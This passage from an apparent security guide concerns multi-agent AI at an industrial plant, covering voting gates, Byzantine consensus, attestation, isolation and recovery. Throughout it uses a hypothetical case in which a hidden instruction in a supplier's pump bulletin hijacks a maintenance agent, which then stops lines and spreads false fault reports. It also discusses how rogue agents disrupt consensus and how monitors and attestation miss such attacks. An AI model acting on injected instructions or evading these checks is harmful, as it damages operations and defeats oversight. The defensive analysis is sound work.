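| Change the order of jobs | Staff can mostly reverse it | Automatic, with a limit per shift |
| Stop one line | The plant loses hours but can restart | Automatic within the limits; the manager decides beyond them |
| Send free text to a supplier | Nobody can take it back | An engineer approves each message |
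| Write to a controller | It could damage a machine | None |

This goes further than the agencies' advice because it would allow some stops without approval. The Fadhili case only partly supports that choice, because the maintenance agent, unlike the agents in that case, can read a hidden instruction. The plant should therefore set its stop allowance low enough that it could tolerate the losses if an attacker used all of it every shift until somebody noticed.

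## Requiring several agents to agree

Even with the policy gate's limits, a rogue maintenance agent could waste some production every shift. Requiring other agents to approve each stop might prevent that. OWASP recommends consensus among agents before high-risk operations. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies want several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve high-stakes actions as well.

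The argument for requiring agreement is that most agents are not rogue, so they will refuse a rogue agent's harmful proposals. It assumes that few agents are rogue at the same time, that the honest ones can recognise a harmful proposal, and that they can reach a decision despite the rogue agent's interference. The agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. OWASP's scenarios include an attacker who forges messages to fake a consensus and another who creates artificial disagreements so that the agents never reach one.

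### Agents that tell different stories

A Byzantine participant is a group member that may behave in any way, including telling different members different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped around a city. The generals must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger and some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing despite *f* traitors only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 generals in total.

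A group of three therefore cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose the coordinator at the example plant tells the scheduling and purchasing agents either to prepare for a repair on line 1 or to carry on, and the two then compare the orders they received. The scheduling agent received "prepare", but the purchasing agent reports receiving "carry on". Either the purchasing agent's report is false or the coordinator gave them different orders, and the scheduling agent cannot tell which.

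If the coordinator is honest, the scheduling agent has to follow its order. The scheduling agent can't distinguish this case from the one where the coordinator is the liar, so it must follow the order in both. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent must follow the order it received, so a lying coordinator can make two honest agents do opposite things.

Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three recipients tells the other two what it heard from the coordinator, then follows the majority. If one recipient lies, the two honest ones outvote it. If the coordinator lies, the three honest recipients all have the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

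Signatures that nobody can forge also solve the problem, for any number of traitors. The scheduling agent could show the purchasing agent the signed order it received from the coordinator, and two conflicting signed orders would expose the coordinator. A plant that signs its agents' messages therefore doesn't need 3*f* + 1 agents. However, the theorem only guarantees that honest agents act on the same order, which may be a bad one.

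### Counting votes at the gate

The plant has a simpler option, because it already has a component that every request must pass. If the agents send their votes directly to the policy gate, only the gate has to decide, and a rogue agent cannot give it two different votes on one request. The thresholds then follow from counting:

- With *f* rogue agents, a rule that requires *f* + 1 approvals guarantees that at least one approver is honest.
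- With 2*f* + 1 voters, the *f* + 1 honest ones can still approve a good request when every rogue agent refuses.

| Rogue agents to withstand | Members needed with unsigned messages and no gate | Voters needed with a gate | Approvals the gate requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

In an example from Yang and colleagues, three of seven agents are malicious, which is too many for the classic guarantee to hold. A gate that required four approvals would still need at least one from an honest agent.

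Having one honest approver gives only limited protection, because an honest agent can be mistaken. To ensure that most approvers are honest, the gate would have to require 2*f* + 1 approvals. The plant would then need 3*f* + 1 voters so that the honest ones could reach that number on their own.

The plant also has to choose *f* without knowing how many agents an attacker can take over. An attacker who can add agents can also add votes, so the number of rogue voters may grow after the plant sets the threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that a claim to withstand a certain fraction of malicious members means little unless the system controls who counts as a member. ASD's ACSC recommends that operators keep a trusted registry of agents and their cryptographic keys and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. The gate should accept one vote from each registered voter and ignore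 any message in which one agent reports how the others voted.

### When agents fail together

Suppose each of three agents has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are compromised is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving an action, and they fail independently, requiring two approvals would cut the risk from 10% to 2.8%. But the risk is still 10% if all three read the same poisoned document and fail together.

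Most real cases lie between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two models make the same error. It applies equally to two agents that are each compromised with probability *p*:

chance that both are compromised = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two events, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. With *p* = 10%, the result is 1% for *ρ* = 0, 4.2% for *ρ* = 0.36 and 10% for *ρ* = 1.

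The value 0.36 is the average correlation between the errors of two models from the same family, in a test where Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims. They measured errors by reading the models' internal activations. For models from different families, the average correlation was 0.26. Yet mixing families only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family.

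The formula helps explain this, because lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the 4.2% to 3.3%, whereas halving *p* reduces it to 2.0%. A plant would gain more by making each voter harder to compromise than by buying its models from different companies.

Adding voters doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth about as much as two independent voters:

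9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more models can never raise the total above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. However, Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

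Models also fail together on tests with clearer right answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%, so a plant that tests its voters two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average.

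Some evidence supports mixing models. Chen found that at equal quality, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups chosen for diversity produced fewer wrong majority votes on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was only 0.18 wrong answers per 100 questions on one benchmark and 4.3 on a much harder one, where the varied groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. Failing to reach a majority is safe when agents are voting on a message to a supplier, but not when a pump is about to fail.

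All of these studies measured mistakes made without an attacker, and hijacking may follow a different pattern. An instruction that hijacks one model may fail against another, as the tests of multi-CaMeL showed. This supports including a resistant model among the voters, but it more strongly supports running every agent on a resistant model.

### Experiments on group decisions

Even honest agents may fail to reach a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another and had up to 50 rounds of discussion. With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of runs ended in agreement on a number that a member of the group had originally proposed. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Success fell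 from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though all the agents were honest. A plant that tells its agents to distrust one another may therefore get fewer decisions from them.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, the group reached agreement even less often. The malicious agents mostly prevented it from settling on any number, which is the kind of artificial disagreement OWASP describes. They seldom got the group to accept a bad number. The test was easier than the generals' problem because malicious agents had to send the same message to everyone.

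In a similar game, a fixed rule outside the models helped a great deal. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, grouped 15 honest agents with varying numbers of malicious ones. Before each agent saw the others' proposals, a conventional program removed the highest and lowest values, one from each end for every malicious agent. With two malicious agents, the groups agreed in 1 of 10 runs without the filter and in all 10 with it. A suitable procedure provably exists for a group of this size, so the failures came from how the models responded to one another's proposals.

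The filter doesn't need an exact count of the attackers. It worked in every run when Anand and Pappas set it for six malicious agents and there were actually none, two or four. But the malicious agents didn't know about the filter, and they pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposed moderate values could evade it. Both experiments also used small models, so the failure rates probably overstate the difficulty for current models.

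At the example plant, such a filter would suit numerical decisions. If several agents estimated how many days a pump had left, the gate could discard the extremes and average the rest. A false estimate would then have to be close to the honest ones to have any effect.

Agreement also depends on which agents can communicate with each other. To guarantee agreement despite *f* Byzantine members with unsigned messages, a network must stay connected after the loss of any 2*f* members. If the plant's agents could communicate only through the coordinator, losing it would cut the others off from one another, so no procedure could guarantee agreement with even one rogue member. In a densely linked network that met the theoretical condition, Anand and Pappas found that the agents usually agreed without the filter and that adding it made little difference.

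*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a design without a leader. Some agents produce answers in parallel, and others score them independently. In designs with a leader, a series of malicious leaders can force the group to restart repeatedly, which is slow when every step requires a language model. Jo reports that the leaderless design tolerates malicious agents and selects better answers.

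The benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that an attack is harder when two agents have to go along with it. Attacks that relied on agents colluding succeeded in 3 to 13% of cases on average, depending on the arrangement, compared with 44 to 47% for attacks that relied on one altered agent. In several of the failed attacks, one agent carried out its part and the other did not. The two kinds of attack involved different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much protection a second approval would add.

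### Stopping a line by vote

If a stop needs *k* approvals from *n* voters, *k* rogue agents can force a needless stop, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block a needed one. Making one attack harder makes the other easier. The table assumes three voters, each with an independent 10% chance of being rogue:

| Rule | Chance that rogue agents can force a stop | Chance that rogue agents can block a stop |
|---|---|---|
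| Any one agent can stop the line | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If one document compromises all three agents together, every figure in the table becomes 10%.

The example plant currently lets the maintenance agent stop a line alone. It could instead require at least two of the maintenance, quality and energy agents to agree, because each has its own evidence about a failing pump and only the maintenance agent reads supplier documents. On Monday morning, the quality and energy agents would have found normal parts and normal power use, so the first stop would not have gone ahead.

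That protection disappears if the quality and energy agents just read and accept the maintenance agent's fault report. They should vote based on their own data before they see the other agents' reasons. Banning false reports would not be enough, since Yang and colleagues cite research in which a group formed a false belief from reports that were each truthful. The maintenance agent could mislead the others in this way by quoting only the noisiest minute of a normal day.

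The gate also has to record refusals. If a false request has a 5% chance of getting the votes it needs on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The gate could therefore send a repeated request to the shift manager unless the sensor readings have changed.

The drawback is that early wear may show up only in the vibration data. The quality and energy agents would then vote against a stop that the pump needs, even if they were working correctly. To address this, the plant could let one vote start the ten-minute hold at low pressure and require a second vote or an engineer's confirmation for a full stop. The machine would be on hold while the other agents voted, so a slow or missing vote would do less harm. A single rogue agent could still cause holds, at $300 each in the earlier example, but not a full stop unless an engineer confirmed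 it.

The gate could require every voter to agree before a message goes to a supplier, because a leak there is worse than a delay. One rogue agent could then block all such messages, but staff would notice and could contact the suppliers themselves.

### Two out of three in safety systems

Safety engineers faced the same choice long before AI agents existed. If a process relies on one temperature sensor, a fault in that sensor can shut the process down needlessly or leave it running when it overheats. Many safety systems therefore use two-out-of-three voting, which shuts the process down when at least two of three sensors read above the limit. One faulty sensor then cannot cause or prevent a shutdown by itself.

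Sensors can fail together too. A technician may miscalibrate all three, or one blocked pipe may feed them all. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two have failed is about 0.03%. If a shared cause accounts for just 5% of each sensor's failures and disables all three, it adds 0.05 percentage points, making the total nearly three times as high.

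Engineers can do a lot to prevent sensors from failing together because they know where to look for shared causes. They can mount the sensors at separate points, give each its own wiring and power supply, buy them from different makers and have different people calibrate them. They can also expose each sensor to a known temperature and check its reading. A simple sensor takes no instructions and no input from other sensors, so a persuasive sentence in a bulletin cannot change what it measures.

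Language-model agents are useful partly because they lack the isolation of simple sensors. They read documents and exchange reports, and they often run on the same model. Nobody can test an agent on every sentence it might read. A blocked pipe affects three sensors only by accident, but an attacker will look for whatever the voting agents have in common. A shared-failure rate measured in ordinary operation could therefore greatly underestimate the rate during an attack. Sensors with their own software or network connections also lose some of their isolation, and the Triton attackers got into several safety controllers at the same plant.

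Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting among computers works only if all the working computers use the same input, but sharing an input doesn't make it correct. If the input is important, the system needs several separate devices to provide it. Similarly, three agents that read the same incorrect pump bulletin can agree on a wrong answer, just as three computers can when they share a faulty sensor.

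The plant could therefore give one of its three votes to a conventional program that compares the pump's vibration with a fixed limit, and require that vote for a full stop. An attacker who compromised both remaining agents could then start a hold, but could not complete the stop unless the vibration actually exceeded the limit or an engineer approved the stop.

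## Controlled hosting and checks on an agent's integrity

The vibration program's vote protects the plant only if the program is still the one engineers installed. Anyone who controls the server it runs on could replace it, or copy its key and vote in its name. The policy gate and the six agents have the same weakness.

Controlled hosting means running agents on infrastructure that the operator governs, which covers:

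- the machine, including who can log in as an administrator;
- the model version, and when it changes;
- the agent's code and standing instructions;
- the tools the agent can call;
- the network connections that leave the machine;
- the credentials the agent uses.

Few plants govern all of these. Where another company governs one, the plant has to rely on a contract instead of its own settings.

### Where to run the agents

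The example plant has three main options for hosting its agents. In a vendor's cloud, the vendor runs the agents and their model and connects them to the plant over the internet. In a private cloud, the plant installs its own agents and model on machines that a provider reserves for it. With servers on site, the plant owns everything.

| | Vendor's cloud | Private cloud | Servers on site |
|---|---|---|---|
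| Machine | Vendor governs | Provider governs | Plant governs |
| Model version | Vendor | Plant | Plant |
| Code and instructions | Mostly the vendor | Plant | Plant |
| Tools | Plant, where requests arrive | Plant | Plant |
| Outgoing connections | Vendor | Plant, through the provider's settings | Plant |
| Credentials | Vendor stores them | Plant, on the provider's machines | Plant |
| Main cost | Fees, and dependence on the vendor | Rent, and staff to maintain the software | Hardware, and staff to maintain all of it |

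Hosting an agent in the vendor's cloud takes the least work, but process settings leave the plant whenever the agent uses them. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside parties. They also warn that a foreign vendor may have to follow its government's directions even when these conflict with a customer's interests. Operators should ask whether a product can run on site or without a constant internet connection, and should keep the right to switch off its AI features.

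Updates are one reason for a plant to control which model version its agents use. A vendor that replaces its model can change the behaviour of every agent overnight, whereas a plant with its own copy can test the new version first. Delaying updates for too long is also dangerous, because a familiar model kept for years might be easier to hijack than a newer one. In the tests of multi-CaMeL, hidden instructions fooled GPT-4.1 far more often than the newer Claude Fable 5.

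Servers on site are not automatically more reliable. Suppose the internet link and the vendor's service together work 99.5% of the time:

0.005 × 8,760 hours = 44 hours a year without agents

If a single on-site server fails once a year and takes two days to replace, the agents are unavailable for 48 hours a year. A spare server would solve this but add to hardware costs. In both cases the MES and the controllers keep running, so production continues without the agents' help.

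Running a capable model on site has become easier. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes how a cluster of up to eight of NVIDIA's DGX Spark computers can run large open models, though this is the manufacturer's own description. Open models may still be weaker than the best commercial ones, but running one locally lets the plant read the activations that some detectors need.

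Some plants will keep the agents' software, tools and credentials on site and rent only the model. The vendor still receives everything the agents put in their prompts. Another company may receive it too, because many agents reach their model through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that a router can read the whole exchange and rewrite the tool calls that come back. At the example plant, a dishonest router could change "line 2" to "line 1" in a stop request, and the gate would receive a valid request from the genuine agent.

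The plant does not need to host every agent in the same place. The purchasing agent works with prices and stock levels and could reasonably run in a vendor's cloud. The maintenance agent reads process settings, so it should run on site unless the plant removes those settings from the agent's data.

### Signed software and models

Controlling the server does not help if the plant installs a tampered component on it. OWASP recommends digital signatures for software and models, version control with peer review, and a verifiable bill of materials. To sign a file, a developer computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. The plant's installer checks the signature with the developer's public key, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. A bill of materials lists a product's components, so when somebody finds a flaw in a software library, the plant can look up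 which agents contain it.

A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. Amazon itself published the altered version of its Q agent, so a signature from Amazon would have been valid. In that case a waiting period would have helped more, with the plant running the update on a test copy while other users discovered the problem. The plant would need an exception to the waiting period for urgent security fixes.

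ASD's ACSC also recommends a list of approved tools and versions, and warns that some tools load new packages while they run. The plant should block such loading, because otherwise it may run code that nobody approved.

### Layers of isolation

The most basic way to isolate agents on a single machine is to run them as separate processes, which have their own memory but share one operating system. Virtual machines provide stronger isolation by giving each agent what looks like its own computer, with its own operating system. If an attacker hijacks a maintenance agent that can run commands, the virtual machine should keep it away from the purchasing agent's files and keys. However, virtual machines use more memory and leave six operating systems to update instead of one.

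A restricted environment of this kind is often called a sandbox, and sandboxes sometimes fail. *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* (Hale, 2026) describes an NVIDIA programme aimed at models escaping from them. The resulting platform, which has more than 100 partners, combines sandboxing with hardware monitoring (Daws, 2026, *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform*). In October, NVIDIA added a reference design that also covers edge systems, meaning computers close to the equipment (Gibson, 2026, *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*). All three sources cover product announcements, and none gives a measured effect on attacks.

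The next layer is the network. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, connected by guarded passages called conduits. The example plant could have separate zones for the safety system, the controllers, the MES and historian, the agents, and the business systems. The agents' only conduit to the MES would run through the policy gate, and they would have none to the controllers or the safety system. A hijacked agent that found a controller's address would then have no route to it.

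The plant can also restrict traffic between agents. Six agents have 6 × 5 = 30 one-way routes for messages, but the plant's work needs only 13. Ten of these connect the coordinator with the other five agents in both directions. The other three routes run from quality to maintenance, energy to scheduling, and maintenance to purchasing. The network can block the remaining 17.

IEC 62443 grades protection from level 1, against accidental misuse, to level 4, against well-funded attackers with specialist skills. An engineer might once have chosen level 2, for deliberate attackers with only general skills, because few intruders understood industrial equipment. Booz Allen's laboratory test suggests that a hijacked agent may supply that knowledge, so level 3 seems a safer choice for anything the agents can reach.

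ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical case without such barriers, in which an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support agent and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents into separate domains. At the example plant, this applies to the maintenance agent, because it reads outside documents and can stop a line.

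### Identities and the registry

Network rules depend on knowing which agent is sending. ASD's ACSC wants every agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and both sides of a connection to authenticate each other. If all six agents shared one key, the MES could not distinguish a stop request by the maintenance agent from one by the energy agent.

A stolen credential works without the agent, so the agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. A thief who copies a 15-minute credential has access for at most 15 minutes, unless he can also obtain new credentials.

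The agencies' registry of permitted agents is useful only if systems refuse any agent or key that is not listed. The MES at the example plant would then reject requests from a planted seventh agent. The registry also becomes a target, because anyone who can edit it can admit an agent. No agent should be able to write to it, and two members of staff could approve each new entry.

The same rule applies to logs, so the plant should keep them on a machine in a different zone, where an agent that takes over the server it runs on cannot reach them.

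According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with.

### What attestation can prove

Attestation is meant to close this gap, but the security bodies disagree about whether it is available. OWASP states in entry T13 that "cryptographic attestation mechanisms for LLMs do not yet exist". ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies tell operators to require proof that agents "are running expected and unmodified code".

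Protected hardware can supply that proof. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a region of a processor whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. If the maintenance agent ran in one, the gate could check it in these steps:

1. The hardware hashes the agent's software as it loads. The result is called the measurement.
2. The gate sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old proof.
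3. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement, the random number and the agent's public key.
4. The gate checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value the plant recorded when it approved the software.
5. If they match, the gate accepts requests made with that key.

Xie and colleagues stress that the measurement identifies the code but does not show that it is harmless. Someone has to audit the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the same measurement.

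By late 2026 several groups had applied this to AI systems:

- Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* includes attestation of the running workload among the guarantees a service provider can give.
- *PAL*M* (2026) attests properties of large generative models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations.
- *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions just before each run. This was a simulation that did not measure the host machine, and it does not check again when a request reaches agents in another organisation.

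*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) builds on two general standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, published in 2023 and 2025, and cites further drafts that were still in progress in May 2026.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of an agent. They ran an agent and its guardrail, a filter for unsafe content, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The check detected the change every time they altered a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the proof or the agent's answer. Answers took 25 to 38% longer. The proof did not cover the model, because it ran elsewhere, behind an ordinary commercial interface.

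The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18 times as much, but only about $1,700 a year, less than half the cost of one needless stop in the earlier example. Keeping measurements up to date may be a greater burden. Every update changes the measurement, and if staff forget to approve the new value, the gate will lock out an uncompromised agent.

Mathematical methods could in principle reduce the need to trust the hardware. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for verifying a language model's computation from end to end. A related technique keeps the data encrypted during the computation, but it is still far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes.

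| What the plant wants to know | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|
| Which software and model weights are running | Yes, with protected hardware |
| Which instructions and tools the agent started with | Yes in principle; *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks them in simulation |
| Which model produced a particular answer | Partly; methods exist in research |
| Whether the model will behave | No |

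OWASP's statement is therefore correct only about the last row. If it means that nobody can prove which model is running, it was arguably out of date when OWASP published it in December 2025, because Jin and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on confidential inference from that June.

A plant that rents a commercial model gets less from attestation, because it cannot inspect the weights. It can only compare the measurement with one the vendor publishes. That comparison would at least reveal an unannounced change of model.

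### A genuine agent that has read the bulletin

Suppose the maintenance agent had run in an enclave on the Monday of the attack. Before the shift, the gate checks the agent and the measurement matches. The agent then reads the pump bulletin and follows the hidden instruction. When it asks for the first stop, the gate checks again, and the measurement still matches even though the agent is compromised, because its weights and code are genuine.

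The check passes because the hardware measured the software as it loaded, and the bulletin arrived later as data. A hash of the standing instructions would also match, because the bulletin is not part of them. The plant could add the agent's working record to the measurement, but that record changes with every document the agent reads, so the gate would need a list of approved values for records that do not exist yet.

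Hashes of the inputs are more useful afterwards. Jin and colleagues designed a proof that covers both the text the agent received and its answer. With a similar proof, Wednesday's investigators could establish which text preceded each stop request.

Attestation also fails to detect any flaw that was already there when the plant approved the software. If someone had trained a hidden trigger into the model, the approved measurement would include it. Similarly, a proof that a guardrail ran is weak evidence that the guardrail works. One guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested missed 46% of the unsafe content, and they warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety.

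The gate would still refuse a replaced model or an altered agent, and a thief could not use the agent's key elsewhere if the key never left the enclave. Attestation also addresses Karnouskos's concern about whoever controls the host, which matters most in a rented cloud. But physical attacks and indirect signals such as timing can reveal what an enclave contains. Even so, if agents that had passed every check misbehaved, the plant could largely rule out altered software and start by examining what the agents had read.

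### The tools that hosting leaves in place

The main objection to relying on controlled hosting is that an agent needs access to do its job, and a hijacked agent keeps that access. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about supercomputer centres in *Attestation is All You Need*. A hijacked agent there has valid credentials and permission to read the data, and it can send the data out through the encrypted connection to its own model. A sandbox that blocked both the data access and the connection would also stop the agent from doing its job.

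Researchers built four attacks to compare defences. A strict sandbox caught two, because only those crossed a hard boundary. Monitoring each agent separately caught none. The researchers' own system caught all four. It records each agent's file access, network connections and programs, and compares them every second with a signed list of what the task allows. They call this "behavioural attestation", although it is closer to a policy check than to proof of which software is running.

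The system was tested on only four attacks, all written by the researchers themselves. It raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but if those actions were independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to 7% would still be consistent with that result. Depending on the attack, a median of 50 to 519 bytes escaped before detection. For comparison, one product's settings at the example plant take up 800 bytes. The system also depends on its list of rules. The plant's maintenance agent is allowed to stop lines and write to the pump supplier, so the attack there might not have broken any of them.

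Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, offer a way to see why hosting misses this attack. Their survey sorts failures by the first of five boundaries to break:

| Boundary | What it should keep apart | In the pump attack |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Users' requests and higher-ranking instructions | Not involved |
| Agent and tool | The content a tool returns and the agent's decisions | Not involved, if the bulletin counts as outside material |
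| Agent and execution | A decision and its real effect | The MES carries out each stop without a further check |
| Agent and agent | One agent's message and another's orders | Other agents act on false fault reports |
| System and environment | Outside material and instructions | The bulletin becomes an order; this breaks first |

Virtual machines, zones and keys mostly strengthen the boundaries around execution and between agents, where they can limit how far damage spreads. The pump attack starts at the boundary between agents. Jing and colleagues give no figure for how much isolation reduces successful attacks. They find that research on execution and isolation between agents is less systematic than research on attacks by users or through outside material.

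Another kind of isolation separates reading from acting, and its effect has been measured. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) first tested 22,899 malicious emails on an assistant based on GPT-5-mini, and 649 of them (2.8%) caused it to send a message it should not have sent. They then split the assistant into a reader agent, which saw the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor agent, which could send messages but saw only the summary.

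| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| None | 649 |
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 (14.2%) |
| Two agents | 2 (0.3%) |
| Two agents and a structured summary | 0 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison somewhat overstates the defences' effect. Cheng and Tsao chose these emails because they had worked once. Language models vary from run to run, so some would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The attackers also did not know about the split. With both defences in place, malicious content still reached 63.7% of the summaries, and an attacker who wrote an email to influence the summary might get the actor to obey it. Cheng and Tsao work for a security vendor and do not report how well the split assistant did its ordinary work.

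*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that keeping outside data in a separate context makes it harder for an agent to combine information, and concludes that current defences reduce the risk of prompt injection but don't eliminate it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that isolation may severely reduce an agent's usefulness in complex tasks.

The split would probably work in the example plant, because reading a pump bulletin is not a complex task. A reader agent with no other tools could fill in the form of new limits that an engineer would otherwise have to type for the maintenance agent. This would protect against the pump attack better than moving all six agents to protected hardware. A false limit could still get through, so the plant should reject any value outside the range in the machine's original manual until an engineer confirms it.

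## Isolating an agent and restoring production

A plant that splits its agents, limits their permissions and checks their software will still miss some attacks, so it needs a plan for when an agent goes rogue. Research offers little help with this plan. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, catalogued 452 safeguards, of which only 14 correct a system after a compromise and only 2 cover recovery.

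### From the alarm to normal running

Suppose the example plant had installed the policy gate and the vibration check before the Monday of the attack. At 9:00 the maintenance agent stops line 1 for "rising vibration". The check finds flat readings, and by 9:05 an engineer has confirmed that the reason was false. The response then has eight steps:

1. **Hold pending actions.** The engineer freezes every request from the agent that the MES has not yet carried out. A stopping sequence already under way runs to its end, because interrupting it could do more damage than the stop.
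2. **Revoke credentials.** The plant's systems refuse the agent's keys, and nothing issues new ones.
3. **Cut messages and network access.** The agent can no longer reach suppliers, the other agents or the shared log.
4. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the agent's working record, memory and retrieved documents, along with the gate's log.
5. **Trace its output.** They list the agents and systems that used its reports.
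6. **Hand over its duties.** Conventional programs and people take over.
7. **Rebuild.** Staff reinstall the agent from a known-good version and clean its memory.
8. **Readmit it by stages.** The agent gets its powers back one at a time.

The first four steps take minutes, and staff can carry them out without knowing the cause. Matsuoka recommends similar first steps, along with making shared storage read-only and switching off automatic forwarding between agents. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* adds that staff should keep a timeline of their decisions.

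To isolate an agent, the plant should cut its machine's connections but leave the machine running until staff have copied the working record that investigators need. Switching the machine off is the quickest way to stop the agent, but it could erase that record.

### How long the agent can keep acting

Some systems accept a signed credential until it expires, without asking whether anyone has withdrawn it. In the worst case, the agent renews its credential just before the engineer detects the problem:

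longest time to act = time to detect + lifetime of the credential

| Credential lifetime | Longest time to act | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 + 60 = 65 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 + 5 = 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Any, if staff can revoke it at once | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The averages assume that detection is equally likely at any point in the credential's life. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) points out that short-lived credentials limit the worst-case loss even when revocation is delayed. This holds only if automatic renewal also stops.

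Shortening credential lifetimes from 60 minutes to 5 increases the renewals needed for six agents from 144 a day to 1,728. It also means that every agent loses access within five minutes if the service that issues the credentials fails.

Orders that an agent has already queued can still run after it loses its credential. Suppose the MES also accepts stops planned for later in the day, and at 9:03 the maintenance agent books one on line 2 for 14:00. With 5-minute credentials the agent loses access by 9:10, but line 2 still stops at 14:00 because the MES checked the credential only when it accepted the booking. The purchasing agent may also have ordered spare pumps at 9:04 under its own valid credential, and revoking the maintenance agent's credential does not affect that order.

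The hold in step 1 must therefore cover the agent's own requests and any that other agents made because of its reports. When a booked stop falls due, the MES should also check again that the agent is still trusted. Staff should review the held requests rather than delete them all, since one may concern a pump that really is worn.

### Tracing what the agent changed

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the object that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that object. At the example plant, revoking the credential blocks the next stop and rebuilding the agent repairs the cause. The derived damage remains until somebody cancels the pump order, restores the schedule and corrects the notes that other agents made about a faulty pump.

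If the plant logs messages between agents, the engineer can trace the false report from the maintenance agent to the coordinator and the purchasing agent, and from the coordinator to the scheduling agent. The engineer must determine whether the report only misled each recipient or also passed on the hidden instruction. A misled agent needs correct information, but a compromised one must go through the same eight steps.

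The survey also calls for anyone who claims a recovery to test whether the old influence is gone and to disclose what they could not inspect. The plant would have to disclose that any process settings already sent are on the supplier's systems, where the plant cannot delete them.

### Why a restart is not enough

Restarting the maintenance agent may clear its working record, but the instruction can survive in several other places:

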